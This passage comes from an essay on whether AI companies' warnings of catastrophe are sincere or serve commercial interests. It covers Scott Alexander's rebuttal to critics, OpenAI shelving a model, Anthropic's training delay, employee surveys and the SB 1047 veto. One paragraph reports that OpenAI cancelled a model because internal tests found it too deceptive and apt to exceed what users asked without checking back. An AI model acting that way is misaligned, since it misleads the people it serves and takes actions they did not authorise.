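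The most detailed reply to these critics is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who also helped write the AI Futures Project's answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander argues that researchers outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and other researchers have given up shares worth millions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology.

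This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear for marketing, though they may still use it that way. An executive can sincerely believe in a danger and still mention it at the most convenient moment, or propose the remedy that suits the company best. Large companies can afford rules that small ones cannot. If a safety team and an audit cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 20% for one with $100 million. The White House accord does not directly have this effect, because it applies only to companies that sign it, but a law modelled on it might.

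If companies hope that warnings will protect them from other complaints, the warnings have not worked well. Anthropic warns about catastrophe more than most rivals but still paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books (The Rio Times, November 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Critics can also use the warnings against the companies. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power, whether or not AI ever causes extinction.

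### Warnings that cost the companies something

When a company loses money by acting on a danger, that suggests its talk of danger is not only a strategy. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

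The cancellation probably lost OpenAI some sales, but not many, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, since customers do not want a model that deceives them. Similarly, drivers do not want cars with faulty brakes, and carmakers are not praised for their concern for humanity when they recall them.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as ordinary quality control, since it applies to a model that does not exist yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This could cost the company a good deal in a fast-moving market, and the benefit to everyone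 else may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Employees' private opinions are useful evidence too, because staff have less reason than executives to repeat a marketing message to a reporter. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. These sources were anonymous, and their accounts are not free of self-interest, since many employees own shares. Still, people who think their employer takes a danger too lightly are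 unlikely to be helping it exaggerate that danger.

Concern about catastrophe could make another systemic harm worse, even if everyone involved is sincere. To reduce the risk of catastrophe, some insiders at AI companies want to keep the most capable models internal and sell only selected products built with them. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The proposal would also benefit the companies, because a few firms would have sole use of the most powerful AI in existence. This is close to the concentration of power that Gebru and colleagues warned about in 2023.

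Whether people profit from a warning or make sacrifices because they believe it does not show whether it is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller sincerely but wrongly believed that the world would end that October, and they left their crops in the fields.

### When dismissing catastrophe pays

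Companies can also profit from denying that there is any danger. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta was letting anyone download its models for free, which strict rules on catastrophic misuse would have made difficult. Clegg's argument was much the same as that of AlgorithmWatch, which criticises Meta.

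California's SB 1047 shows how the argument can work in practice. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that it might burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as harmful. The veto spared the largest developers new duties and imposed none on developers of smaller models, even though his second reason sounds like a plea to take other risks more seriously. OpenAI had opposed the bill, although its chief executive had signed the extinction statement the year before.
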